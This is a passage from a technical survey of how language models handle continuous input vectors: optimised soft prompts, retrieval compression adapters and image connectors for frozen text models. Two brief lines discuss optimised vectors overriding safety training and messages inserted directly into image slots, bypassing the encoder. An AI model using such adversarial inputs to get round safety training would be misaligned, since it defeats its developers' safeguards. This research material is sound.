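| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 792 |

Llama 3.1 8B also reproduced 1,568 tokens of fan fiction from one vector. The fan fiction was published after the model's release, so memorised training text can't explain the result. With 16 vectors, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, slightly less than 16 times as many as with one.

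The limit depends on how unpredictable a text is, not on its length. In Llama 3.1 8B, one vector lowered the total loss by an average of 4,866 bits for novels and 4,541 bits for random words. If the model treated every vector as the nearest of its 128,256 tokens, a vector could convey at most log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits. The model must therefore respond differently to a vast number of vectors that share the same nearest token.

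This doesn't require extreme precision, because 4,866 bits over 4,096 entries is only about 1.2 bits per entry. The vector takes up more disk space than the text it reproduces.

Kuratov and colleagues didn't measure the length of these vectors or their distance from the token embeddings, so we don't know how far off-manifold they are by either test. Using 64-token passages and Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, they ran the search several times for each passage from different random starting points and compared the resulting vectors. Vectors for the same passage almost never had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and many were no more alike than vectors for different passages. When Kuratov and colleagues moved in a straight line between two vectors for the same passage, the model made errors somewhere along the line in every case they examined. The model gave sensible answers all along the path from "apples"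 to "bananas", but answering sensibly about fruit is much easier than reproducing 64 tokens exactly.

### Arbitrary and optimised vectors

In these results, a search selected the vectors for their effect on the model. Finding such a vector proves that some input produces a given response, but the off-manifold claim is about how a model responds to vectors that nobody has fitted to it, such as blends and raw hidden states.

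Gradient descent's success in finding vectors that reproduce chosen texts is almost no evidence of whether an arbitrary vector would lead to fluent text or gibberish. Suppose, as the results for random-word texts suggest, that nearly every string of 200 words from the list has some vector that makes Llama 3.1 8B reproduce it. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings, and if the model always picks the most probable token, no vector can produce two of them. On average, then, the vectors for any one string make up at most one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of all the vectors someone might try at random, yet gradient descent still finds one.

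The tokenizer experiments fit this distinction, because the hypernetwork's vectors were optimised for the frozen model and the FOCUS averages were not.

Khashabi and colleagues found prompts that resemble C++ code but classify film reviews. These prompts are evidence that a text-only model can respond coherently to unfamiliar vectors, but also that it is fragile, because its responses can change sharply between similar vectors. If a model responded in nearly the same way to every vector around a token embedding, the researchers could not have found such prompts. Optimised inputs could also override a model's safety training. Kuratov and colleagues name altering the behaviour of aligned models as a possible misuse, though they did not test it.

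### A vector for each new document

A search that takes minutes per text is too slow for a system that has to read new documents. An adapter is a small network trained to convert any new document into an input vector in one pass. Adapters are also a harder test of the language model, because it receives vectors that no search has checked individually.

*xRAG* (2024) applies this idea to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up a relevant document and adds its text to the prompt. The search engine already stores a vector for each document, which it uses to match documents to questions. *xRAG* passes this vector, E, through a two-layer network, W, and gives the result to the language model in place of the text. Each document then takes up one position instead of an average of 175 tokens. The search engine and the language model stay frozen, and W has only 0.46% of the total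 parameters when the model is Mistral 7B. The design borrows from systems that use a similar trained map for image features.

W learns in two stages. In the first, the model receives W(E) with an instruction to paraphrase it, and training adjusts W to make the original document more probable. The second stage uses about a million examples of question answering, reading comprehension and summarisation, with the loss

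−log p(answer | W(E), question) + α × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions with the vector differ from its predictions with the full text. The constant α weights this term.

The table gives scores in percent for Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. HotpotQA requires several steps of reasoning, and FactKG involves judging whether a claim is true. The averages include three more scores.

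| Test | Mistral, no document | Mistral, full text | Mistral, one vector | Mixtral, no document | Mixtral, full text | Mixtral, one vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.3 | 42.7 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| TriviaQA | 57.1 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 74.1 |
| HotpotQA | 27.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 32.9 | 43.5 | 39.7 |
| FactKG | 54.8 | 67.8 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Average | 36.5 | 43.6 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 46.2 | 46.9 |

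With Mistral, one vector gave 83% of the average benefit of the full text. The system used 3.53 times fewer arithmetic operations and ran 1.64 times faster. The vector was less useful on HotpotQA and FactKG, which require reasoning about details in the document.

Some of the gain may not come from the documents. W can learn a component that is the same for every document and works like a soft prompt, for instance by making the model answer in the short form that scores well on the tests. On the four question-answering sets, Mistral averages 37.3% without a document and 44.6% with *xRAG*, while a version of Mistral fine-tuned on the same examples averages 39.8%, so about a third of the improvement could be due to the training examples. Giving the model the vector of an unrelated document would be a more direct test.

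The vector's advantage over the full text with Mixtral also needs an explanation, because a vector computed from a document can't contain more information than the document. *xRAG* attributes the advantage partly to misleading documents. Adding the full text turned about a quarter of Mixtral's previously correct answers into wrong ones, whereas adding the vector did this to only about 15%. The same pattern would appear if Mixtral relied less on the vector than on the text. In that case, the vector would also correct fewer of Mixtral's original mistakes than the text would, and it did.

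When W was trained only on the paraphrasing stage, Mistral averaged 37.9% on the question-answering sets, barely more than with no document. Vectors optimised for paraphrasing a document were therefore not automatically good for answering questions about it.

Even so, the trained W produced useful vectors for questions outside its training set, with documents from a collection of 37 million passages. A two-layer network like W maps similar document embeddings to similar input vectors. Therefore, at least some of the vectors that a frozen model can use are not isolated points that each require a separate search.

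### Training the model to read the vectors

*REFRAG* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model as well as the adapter. It splits retrieved documents into chunks of 8, 16 or 32 tokens, and a small encoder turns each chunk into one vector. LLaMA-2-7B receives these vectors along with the token embeddings of the question.

Lin and colleagues first freeze the language model and train the encoder and a projection layer to produce vectors from which the model can reconstruct each chunk. They then unfreeze the model and train the whole system to predict the text that follows a compressed passage. In both stages, they gradually increase the share of examples with many chunks. When they skipped this preparation and trained the language model directly on the encoder's output, its predictions did not improve, even on the reconstruction task. As with Coconut, training on continuous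 inputs was not enough unless they were introduced gradually.

With a context of 16,384 tokens and chunks of 16, the first token of the answer arrived 16.5 times sooner than with the full text when the system had already computed and stored the chunk vectors, and 8.6 times sooner when it had to compute them on the spot. With chunks of 32 and stored vectors, the first token arrived 30.85 times sooner.

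On scientific papers, LLaMA-2-7B had an average loss per token of 1.254 with none of the preceding text and 1.069 with all 2,048 tokens of it. Lin and colleagues' model had a loss of 1.103 with chunks of 32 tokens and 1.062 with chunks of 8. The compressed inputs can't have been more informative than the full text, but Lin and colleagues' model had received further training on books and scientific papers, which the standard LLaMA had not.

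A fairer comparison uses a LLaMA model fine-tuned on the same question-answering data. With up to ten retrieved passages each, the two systems performed about equally on average over 16 tasks, but Lin and colleagues' model produced its first token 5.26 times faster. Given equal time, their model could process eight passages while LLaMA processed one, and its average score was 1.22% higher.

Accuracy dropped severely on BoolQ, which is not apparent from the averages. The fine-tuned LLaMA scored 29.2% with one passage, while the compressed model scored 3.3% with eight. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so both models must often have answered in a form that the strict scoring rejected. The drop is more likely a failure to give a plain yes or no than a failure to understand the passages, but it contradicts the paper's claim of no loss in accuracy.

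None of this training used images, so a model can learn to use continuous inputs without them. However, the tests used only vectors from the encoder the model had trained with, so they don't show that it would handle hidden states or messages from another model.

Many later systems freeze the language model that writes the answer. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) describes the most common design, in which a language model reads the text followed by K extra learned vectors. Its final hidden states at those K positions become the frozen model's input. LatentMAS also uses hidden states as inputs, but here they are trained to suit the receiving model. *Compressing Long Context into Answer-Aligned Memory Embeddings for LLM Inference* (2026) also keeps the answering model frozen, training only the encoder and a connecting network. *ARC-Encoder* (2025) uses one encoder for several language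 models, with a small trained map for each that adds less than 1% new parameters.

*Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (2026) writes the compressed text into the frozen model's KV cache instead of the input, because a vector that reaches every layer has more influence than one that enters only at the first. Earlier compressors of this kind could copy the keys and values from the language model's own cache. This encoder's architecture differs from the language model's, so it needs a trained projection to produce them.

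## Images fed to a frozen text-only model

The design of *xRAG* is based on image-reading systems. In some of these, the language model can describe pictures and answer questions about them, even though its weights haven't changed since it was trained on text.

### Encoder, connector and image vectors

A vision-language model usually consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, often one for each square patch. The connector converts these vectors to the width of the language model's token embeddings. The language model then receives them in the positions reserved for the image, alongside the text embeddings.

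*Vision Inference Former* (2026) calls this the prevalent design and lists the common connectors: a single linear map, a small multi-layer network, or a Q-Former. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that a Q-Former uses a fixed set of learned query vectors, for example 32 or 64, to gather information from all the patches. The language model therefore receives the same number of vectors for every image.

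For a picture with encoder outputs v₁ to vₙ and a caption with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

−[log p(y₁ | c(v₁), …, c(vₙ)) + log p(y₂ | c(v₁), …, c(vₙ), e(y₁)) + …]

where c is the connector and e looks up a token's embedding. The gradient passes back through the frozen language model to the image vectors, just as in prompt tuning, and from there to the weights that produced them.

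### Training only the encoder

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) built Frozen, an early system of this kind, in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. Its language model had 7 billion parameters and was trained only on web text. They attached a randomly initialized image encoder and trained the encoder on about three million captioned images. It turned each image into two vectors of 4,096 numbers, and using two vectors worked better than using one or four.

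Frozen was trained only to caption single images, but it could also answer questions about them. In one selected example, it was shown a photograph of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, and it named the Wright brothers. The training captions replaced names with general words such as "person", so this fact must have come from the language model's training on text.

The table shows percent accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The "four examples" are questions placed in the prompt with their images and answers.

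| System | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 38.2 |
| Frozen, with every image blacked out | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Language model fine-tuned as well | 24.0 | 29.2 |
| Whole system trained from scratch | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The encoder in the second row was still trained, but it could only learn a constant soft prompt. The pictures themselves therefore added 3.3 points without examples and 4.9 points with four. Fine-tuning the language model on captions made the answers worse, which Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute to the small amount of caption data compared with the model's original training text.

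### One linear map between two frozen models

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues froze the image encoder as well as the language model. Their method, LiMBeR, trains a single linear map from the encoder's output to the input of GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. For the largest encoder output, this map has about 12.6 million weights.

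The image encoders differed in how much their training relied on language. BEIT learned, without labels, to fill in hidden parts of pictures; NF-ResNet learned to sort pictures into named categories; and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. The next table gives CIDEr-D scores on two captioning datasets and, in the last two columns, accuracy on visual questions. CIDEr-D scores are higher when captions share more informative words with human-written ones.

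| Image vectors from | NoCaps | COCO | Questions, no examples | Questions, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | – | – | 20.6 | 37.0 |
| NF-ResNet, random weights | 5.0 | 4.8 | 25.3 | 37.4 |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 22.3 | 24.9 | 31.7 |
| NF-ResNet | 28.5 | 36.2 | 27.6 | 39.2 |
| BEIT, fine-tuned to classify images | 45.3 | 51.0 | – | – |
| CLIP | 43.9 | 54.9 | 33.3 | 40.3 |
| CLIP, with encoder and GPT-J also tuned (MAGMA) | 38.7 | 47.5 | 24.6 | 41.5 |

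The encoder's training made a large difference. BEIT's NoCaps score rose from 18.9 to 45.3 after it was trained to classify images, although GPT-J had not changed. In a test with animal photographs, the captions named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet and 13% with BEIT. BEIT's mistakes were usually close, such as one furry woodland animal in place of another. Merullo and colleagues also trained simple classifiers directly on BEIT's vectors, and these had trouble with fine categories too, so much of the weakness was in the vectors before they reached GPT-J.

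An encoder with random weights produced almost useless captions but raised zero-shot question-answering accuracy from 20.6% to 25.3%. This gain probably came from a constant component of the map, and some of *xRAG*'s gain may have too. Comparison with a model that receives no vectors can therefore exaggerate how much information the model gets from the picture.

Like *xRAG*'s adapter, LiMBeR's map produces usable vectors without a separate search for each one. BEIT's vectors have 1,024 entries, so a linear map can send them only to a 1,024-dimensional slice of GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional input space. Vectors for pictures the map never trained on also land in this slice, and GPT-J can describe many of those pictures. GPT-J can therefore use large, regular families of vectors, although the right slice had to be found by training.

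### The same design with a much larger model

Researchers still train only the connector when studying how language models process images, as in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) and *LatentLens* (2026). In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), Lee, O'Neill and colleagues applied this design to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They trained a connector of about 50 million parameters to link the image encoder of another model, Kimi K2.6, to GLM-5.2. The table compares the system's accuracy with and without the images. MMMU and MMMU-Pro contain exam questions with pictures, and BLINK tests visual perception.

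| Test | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| BLINK, one image per question | 41.7 | 50.9 |
| BLINK, several images per question | 37.8 | 39.6 |

BLIP-2, an earlier system with a frozen language model and a Q-Former, scored 34.0% on MMMU. GLM-5.2 scores far higher than that without the images, so its 71.4% does not by itself show better vision. The 14.5 points that the images add on MMMU-Pro are more informative.

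The size of the frozen model also matters. With the same encoder, data and method, accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose from 31.9% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 41.3% with 8 billion and 45.3% with 14 billion, then fell to 43.4% with 32 billion. Accuracy without images stayed flat, so the gains up to 14 billion parameters came from larger text-only models using the images better.

Liu and colleagues claim that a vector mapped linearly from another model typically destabilises a text-only one. This connector is relevant to that claim because its starting point included such a mapping. Lee and colleagues began with Kimi's own connector, which produces vectors for Kimi's language model. They fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from Kimi's token embeddings to the new model's, and added it to the end of the connector. The fit was poor in the cases they measured. For the Qwen3 models, mapped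 embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.36 to 0.50 with the real ones.

Nevertheless, GLM-5.2's training loss started at 0.86 per token, a typical probability of about 42% for each correct token. The loss would have been much higher if the mapped vectors had made the model produce gibberish. This evidence is limited because the model received the correct preceding tokens at each step, and Lee and colleagues don't report its loss without images.

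### What frozen models do worse

Few experiments compare a frozen language model with a fine-tuned one while keeping everything else the same, and the early ones don't clearly favour fine-tuning. In Merullo and colleagues' comparison, MAGMA's accuracy on the questions with four examples was 1.2 percentage points higher than the linear map's, but its captions were worse. The MAGMA paper reported 43.8% on the same test, which would put MAGMA 3.5 points ahead.

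Frozen trailed systems built for a single task by a much wider margin. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues added VQAv2 questions to the encoder's training data, Frozen reached 48.4%, while Oscar, a model fully trained for the task, scored 73.8%. On OKVQA, whose visual questions require outside knowledge, that version of Frozen scored 19.6%, compared with 39.4% for a specialised system trained on OKVQA.

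Later connectors closed most of this gap. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, list scores for several systems with frozen language models. Their connector, with 7 million trained parameters, reached 63.5% on VQAv2 and 33.0% on OKVQA. DePALM, with 18 million, reached 70.1% and 37.7%. The comparison is loose because the systems differ in their encoders and training data, but it suggests that the frozen language model did not cause most of Frozen's deficit.

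Questions with several images remain a serious weakness. On these BLINK questions, GLM-5.2 failed to give a readable answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% without images. Its connector had trained only on single-image conversations. In LiMBeR's tests with BEIT, four example images lowered accuracy to 31.7%, below the 37.0% that GPT-J achieved with the text alone. The prompt with four images contained 980 image vectors, far more than in training, and both failures look like context faults.

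Some of these weaknesses can be reduced without changing the language model. Lee and colleagues combined the images for each question into one picture, then trained GLM-5.2's connector on 1,000 examples of a single visual skill. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at finding matching points in two photographs, and from 57.8% to 84.4% at judging visual similarity. On another matching task, based on the function of an object's parts, accuracy rose by 10 points on BLINK but fell slightly on a separate test set. They didn't fine-tune GLM-5.2 itself, so it is unclear how much more that would have helped.

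### Inside the frozen model

The connector produces image vectors that are far from any token embedding, which suggests that it does not simply translate each picture into words. Lee and colleagues compared each image vector with the row of GLM-5.2's embedding table closest to it in direction. After they subtracted the average embedding, the cosine with the closest row averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same lengths. Both correspond to angles of nearly 87 degrees, so by this measure the image vectors are about as far off-manifold as random ones. GLM-5.2 can still use them, so distance from the embedding table is a poor guide to whether a text-only model can use a vector.

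Shukor and Cord examined the direction and length of vectors, mainly in Vicuna, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters. Image vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, as did text vectors, but the two groups stayed apart through all the layers. The cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector was only about 0.1. Video and audio vectors, fed in through separate connectors, formed additional groups.

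The image vectors were also much longer than the text vectors at the input. They remained longer in all layers of models whose connector was trained for one task, but in a model trained on many tasks, the difference was mainly in the early layers. Text vectors changed direction sharply in the first layers, while image vectors changed much less. Li and colleagues found the same kind of difference.

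The lengths grew as the connector trained. Shukor and Cord don't explain the growth, but normalisation offers one possible reason. Suppose that the connector ends in a matrix W, and that the loss depends only on the direction of the vectors it produces. Multiplying W by a constant then leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient G is at right angles to W, and a step of size η gives

‖W − ηG‖² = ‖W‖² + η²‖G‖²

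Every step makes both W and the image vectors longer. This is only approximately true in a real model, because an input's length still affects the residual stream, and researchers use optimisers that don't follow the plain gradient.

Normalisation also helps explain why the model still works despite the extra length. Shukor and Cord found that it brings image and text vectors to similar lengths inside each layer. After the attention step, the cosine between the two groups rose to 0.45. They argue that this architecture, with its residual stream, is one of the main reasons text-only models can handle other kinds of input.

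Every connector they tested had been trained to suit the model, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the connector's training. They also report that the model uses largely the same weights for images and text. For each kind of input, they selected the most important weights, then divided the number shared by two selections by the number in at least one of them. The result was 0.69 for two sets of visual questions and 0.65 for visual questions and written captions. Two random selections would score 0.54 if each kept 70% of the weights, or 0.33 if each kept half. The selection method also favours large weights whatever the input, so it accounts for some of the remaining overlap.

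### Where pictures turn into words

Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for where a frozen model converts image content into language. They used a linear map to connect a text-only transformer to an image encoder trained without labels. According to the summary in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), the conversion happened after the early layers. Schwettmann and colleagues found individual neurons deeper in the model that responded to particular visual concepts, contributed the corresponding words, and had a causal effect on the captions.

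Lee and colleagues at first found the same pattern in GLM-5.2. In a photograph of a dog on grass, the logit lens began to favour "dog" at the dog's patches only in the middle layers. They then used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the final score of each word. This lens favoured "dog" over "grass" at the dog's patches from layer 12 of 78, and in a stricter comparison it could distinguish dogs from cats from the first layer. Lee and colleagues conclude that the connector already supplies the concepts, and that the language model translates them into its vocabulary.

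The two accounts are compatible because a vector can encode the presence of a dog in a patch well before its direction resembles that of the word "dog". The early signal may also depend on the model, since the Jacobian lens showed nothing comparable in the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector had risen from 0.02 to 0.91 by GLM-5.2's last layer, but the image and text vectors were still largely separable there.

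### What a frozen backbone implies

Image training changes none of the frozen language model's weights, so the model responds to a given vector in a given context exactly as it did before. Everything the system has learned about images is in the encoder or the connector, which now supplies vectors that the model could already use.

A connector can learn habits as well as visual knowledge. Lee and colleagues first trained their connectors on answers without reasoning. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters then reasoned in only 19% of its MMMU-Pro responses, even though the prompt had switched its reasoning mode on. Training the connector further, with rewards for reasoning and for correct answers, restored the reasoning. The language model itself did not change, so the image vectors must have been acting partly as an instruction to answer without reasoning.

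Freezing the model also leaves its response to other vectors unchanged. If a text-only model produces gibberish from a raw hidden state, a vision-language model with the same frozen backbone will too, provided the state goes straight into an image slot in the same context. Frozen and LiMBeR support the conclusion that text-only models already respond sensibly to many vectors that look nothing like token embeddings. They can't support the claim that image training makes a language model less brittle, because the language model's weights don't change.

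The model's tolerance for changes to a working image vector depends on the direction of the change. Lee and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 pictures of dogs and changed its vectors at the image positions, partway through the network. They added a vector a fifth as long as the average vector there, in the direction that the Jacobian lens associates with "cat". This made "cat" score higher than "dog" in at least 22 of 24 cases. Adding a vector of the same length in a random direction did so in at most one case.

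A vision-language model with a frozen backbone can still be more robust as a whole system if unfamiliar input enters before the connector. Lee and colleagues added very strong noise to pictures given to GLM-5.3, a newer text-only model with its own connector. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 62.7% to 41.3%, about the same as its 41.9% without images. The model lost the information in the pictures but could still answer from the text. The encoder and connector may have turned the noisy pictures into harmless vectors, or GLM-5.3 may have coped with strange ones. A message inserted directly in the image slots would bypass both the encoder and the connector, so any added protection would have to come from changes to the language model's own weights.

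## Language models trained on images

Most developers of vision-language models train both the connector and the language model on images. This changes the language model's weights, so it may also change how the model responds to unfamiliar vectors. Researchers disagree about whether such training makes a model tolerant of continuous inputs in general, or only of vectors like those from its own connector.

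### Training the connector, then the language model

Training usually has two stages. Li and colleagues use both in their experiments, which follow the design of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. The first stage trains the connector on about 558,000 captioned images. The second trains the whole system on images with instructions and answers. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, is 0.001 in the first stage and 0.00001 for the language model in the second. The connector is trained first because an untrained connector produces meaningless vectors, and a language model trained on them would adapt to noise.

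In *AlignVLM*, Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) instead trained the encoder, connector and language model together from the start, on 8.1 million captioned images. They report that this improved performance and made the connector's training more stable. They then trained all three parts on a large collection of documents, and finally froze the encoder and trained the connector and language model to answer questions.

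The loss has the same form as when the language model is frozen, and the only image vectors in it are the connector's outputs at image positions. As in text training, the loss does not specify how the model should respond to any other vector.

Image training covers a continuous region of the input space, not just isolated points as text training does. The region shifts as the connector learns, so the language model receives many different vectors. But the region is thin, for the same reason as the slice LiMBeR's map could reach with BEIT. LLaVA-1.5's connector can bend that slice but can't add dimensions to it, so an arbitrary vector will almost surely lie outside the region.

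### Models trained on both from the start

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compares models trained on text and images from the start (Chameleon and Emu3) with models built on an existing language model (LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U).

Chameleon and Emu3 convert each image into tokens from a fixed image vocabulary and look up a vector for each token, as they do for words. They have therefore trained on a huge number of images without receiving a continuous input. Training models like these on images gives no reason to expect them to tolerate arbitrary vectors.

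Image and text hidden states also stay separate in Chameleon and Emu3. Their median cosine similarity is below 0.10 at every layer of Chameleon. In Emu3 it starts at about 0.2 and falls to 0, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rises from 0.2 to 0.5. When Serra and colleagues grouped the hidden states by similarity, every group in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only images or only text, but the late layers of the other four models had mixed groups. Two of those four, Janus and VILA-U, can also generate images, so that ability alone doesn't explain the separation.

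In Chameleon and Emu3, most information about a picture reaches the text through a single position, the marker that ends the image. Blocking the text's attention to this marker harmed captions more than blocking attention to all the image positions. In the other models, the text draws on many image positions. The effect of a foreign vector in an image slot could therefore depend on how the model passes information from images to text, as well as whether it can process the vector.

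### How long the image vectors are

In models with a connector, image vectors still differ in length from text embeddings after image training. Li and colleagues measured average lengths in four models.

| Model | Encoder output | Connector output | Token embedding | Connector output ÷ token embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
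| Kimi-VL | 137.9 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

All of these models except LLaVA-1.5 have a normalisation layer in the connector, which evidently doesn't guarantee a match. The lengths also vary widely around their averages. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that image vectors in LLaVA-1.5 had lengths from about 10 to 1,000, while text embeddings ranged from about 0.3 to 1.

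To find out whether the mismatch does harm, Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with image vectors normalised to the typical length of text embeddings. They tested it on 3,000 questions about the positions of coloured shapes, where knowledge of ordinary scenes doesn't help. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.3%, and to 64.8% when they also added features from the encoder's middle layers. On CV-Bench 2D, an existing test of spatial skills, normalisation alone raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.9%. On three general tests, the gain was below 0.6 points.

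Qi and colleagues argue that long image vectors produce large attention scores, which the model learns to scale down, and that this makes it less sensitive to each patch's position. Li and colleagues object that the model normalises each vector before computing attention, which removes the effect of its length on the scores. Their objection is correct for pre-norm models such as LLaVA-1.5. The harm is more likely to come from the residual stream, where each layer changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

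Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two other language models in the LLaVA-1.5 design. With Llama 3.2 3B, normalising the image vectors raised the average over nine tests from 59.0% to 62.0%. With Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the scores on two of five image tests. The normalisation layer had to multiply its output by about 0.013 to match Qwen's short embeddings, which also shrank the gradient that trains the connector by a factor of about 75. When they scaled the gradient back up, all five scores were 0.2 to 2.4 points higher than without normalisation.

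The largest gain was on MMLU, a text-only test, where Llama scored 45.2% after ordinary image training and 53.2% after training with normalised vectors. MMLU prompts contain no image vectors, so the gain must come from a difference in how training changed the language model's weights. Long image vectors apparently caused changes that harmed the model's handling of text. Li and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so chance could account for part of the 8-point gap.

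### Which text they resemble

An image vector is usually closer in direction to the hidden state of a word in context than to a token embedding. *LatentLens* tests this by running about three million image captions through the language model and storing the hidden states for their words at eight layers. It then finds the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity to an image vector, and GPT-5 judges whether any of the five words fits the image patch or the rest of the picture. GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with human ratings of 1,020 cases.

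The table compares this method with a search for the nearest token embeddings. Each figure is the percentage of image vectors with at least one fitting word. The ranges for the frozen models cover different layers and encoders, and the figures for the trained models are averages over layers.

| Language model | Weights during image training | Nearest token embeddings | Nearest words in context |
|---|---|---|---|
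| OLMo 7B | Frozen | 34–62 | Mostly 60–85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Frozen | 20–50 | Mostly 60–85 |
| Qwen2 7B | Frozen | Under 20 | Mostly 60–85 |
| Molmo 7B-D | Trained | Typically 11–35 | 86 |
| Molmo 72B | Trained | 70 | 78 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, LLaVA-1.5 7B | Trained | Typically 11–35 | 55–62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Trained | Typically 11–35 | 33–35 |

Across all 15 models, the averages were 68% for words in context and 32% for token embeddings. The logit lens, which uses the output table, averaged 24%. It found fitting words for fewer than a quarter of the image vectors in the early layers of the frozen models, but for 60% to 80% in the late layers of OLMo.

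A larger collection of words gives each image vector more chances of a match, but this explains only part of the difference. With a thousandth of the stored states, the method still found fitting words for 58% of vectors, compared with 72% for the full set in the same three models. A more serious limit is that the nearest stored state can be far from the image vector, so a fitting word doesn't show that the model has received anything close to that vector before.

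The best matches for vectors at the input usually came from the middle layers. Most came from layer 8 with OLMo and the SigLIP encoder, and from layer 16 with Qwen2 and SigLIP. All six models with trained weights showed the same pattern. Long vectors change direction slowly, which may explain this. If a vector barely changes direction in the early layers, it must already point in a direction that the middle layers can use. *LatentLens* also reports that image vectors change very little from layer to layer.

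In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model needs its early layers to process image vectors. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which the image vectors enter partway through the language model. The average score was 52.7 with the normal design, 53.2 when the vectors entered at layer 4, 53.3 at layer 5 and 52.9 at layer 6. It fell to 51.9 at layer 8 and 51.3 at layer 10. The first few layers therefore contribute little to how this model uses images.

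The shift towards the middle layers probably comes from the connector's training, since frozen and trained language models both show it. The image vectors that a language model receives from a trained connector are closer in direction to its own middle-layer hidden states than to its token embeddings.

### Vectors that carry nothing about the picture

Fan and colleagues also found that many of the vectors LLaVA-1.5 receives from its connector are nearly the same for every picture. They grouped image vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. According to the supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, the largest group contained about 30% of each picture's vectors, and its centre hardly moved between pictures, with an average similarity above 0.98. They call these vectors "dead". A smaller set, which they call "sinks", is also nearly constant across pictures, and some of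 its members receive a lot of attention inside the language model. Only about 60% of the vectors carry information about the specific picture.

Removing the dead vectors raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of informative ones lowered it to 50.1. The benefit was largest in tests where the model must locate an object from a description; one score there rose from 64.5% to 68.4%. Removing the sinks made almost no difference.

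The paper's abstract presents this division as a general property of vision-language models, but the supplement reports that Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL lack the repetitive group. Fan and colleagues suspect that this group comes from LLaVA's CLIP encoder. The 30% figure therefore describes LLaVA-1.5 and closely related models, and newer models train on more varied image vectors.

### Forcing pictures into blends of token embeddings

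Masry and colleagues take the off-manifold problem as the starting point for their design. They argue that an ordinary connector can produce vectors outside the region that the language model learned from text, and that these noisy, out-of-distribution inputs reduce performance. Their connector, called ALIGN, can produce only blends of token embeddings. For an encoder output f, it computes

p = softmax(LayerNorm(W₂ LayerNorm(W₁ f)))

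image vector = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

LayerNorm is an older method similar to RMSNorm, except that it also subtracts the mean. W₁ converts f to the width of the language model. W₂, which starts as a copy of the language model's output table, gives a score to each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The result is a weighted average of the token embeddings, so it always lies in their convex hull.

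"AlignVLM" compared four connectors, using Llama 3.2 3B and the same training data for each, on nine tests involving documents, charts, tables or text in photographs. ALIGN averaged 58.8%. The connector from Ovis, which blends vectors from a separate table learned for images, averaged 54.7%. An ordinary multi-layer network averaged 53.1%, and a Perceiver Resampler, which uses learned queries to gather information from the patches, averaged 50.7%. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, ALIGN scored 79.6% and the multi-layer network 71.5%.

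ALIGN and Ovis both form weighted averages, so the 4-point gap between them suggests that using the text table helps, beyond any benefit of averaging. But ALIGN also has a much better starting point, because W₂ contains about 394 million weights copied from a trained language model. The tests also favour ALIGN, since documents are mostly text. Its errors show a pull towards common words, as when it read "Gorden" as "Garden".

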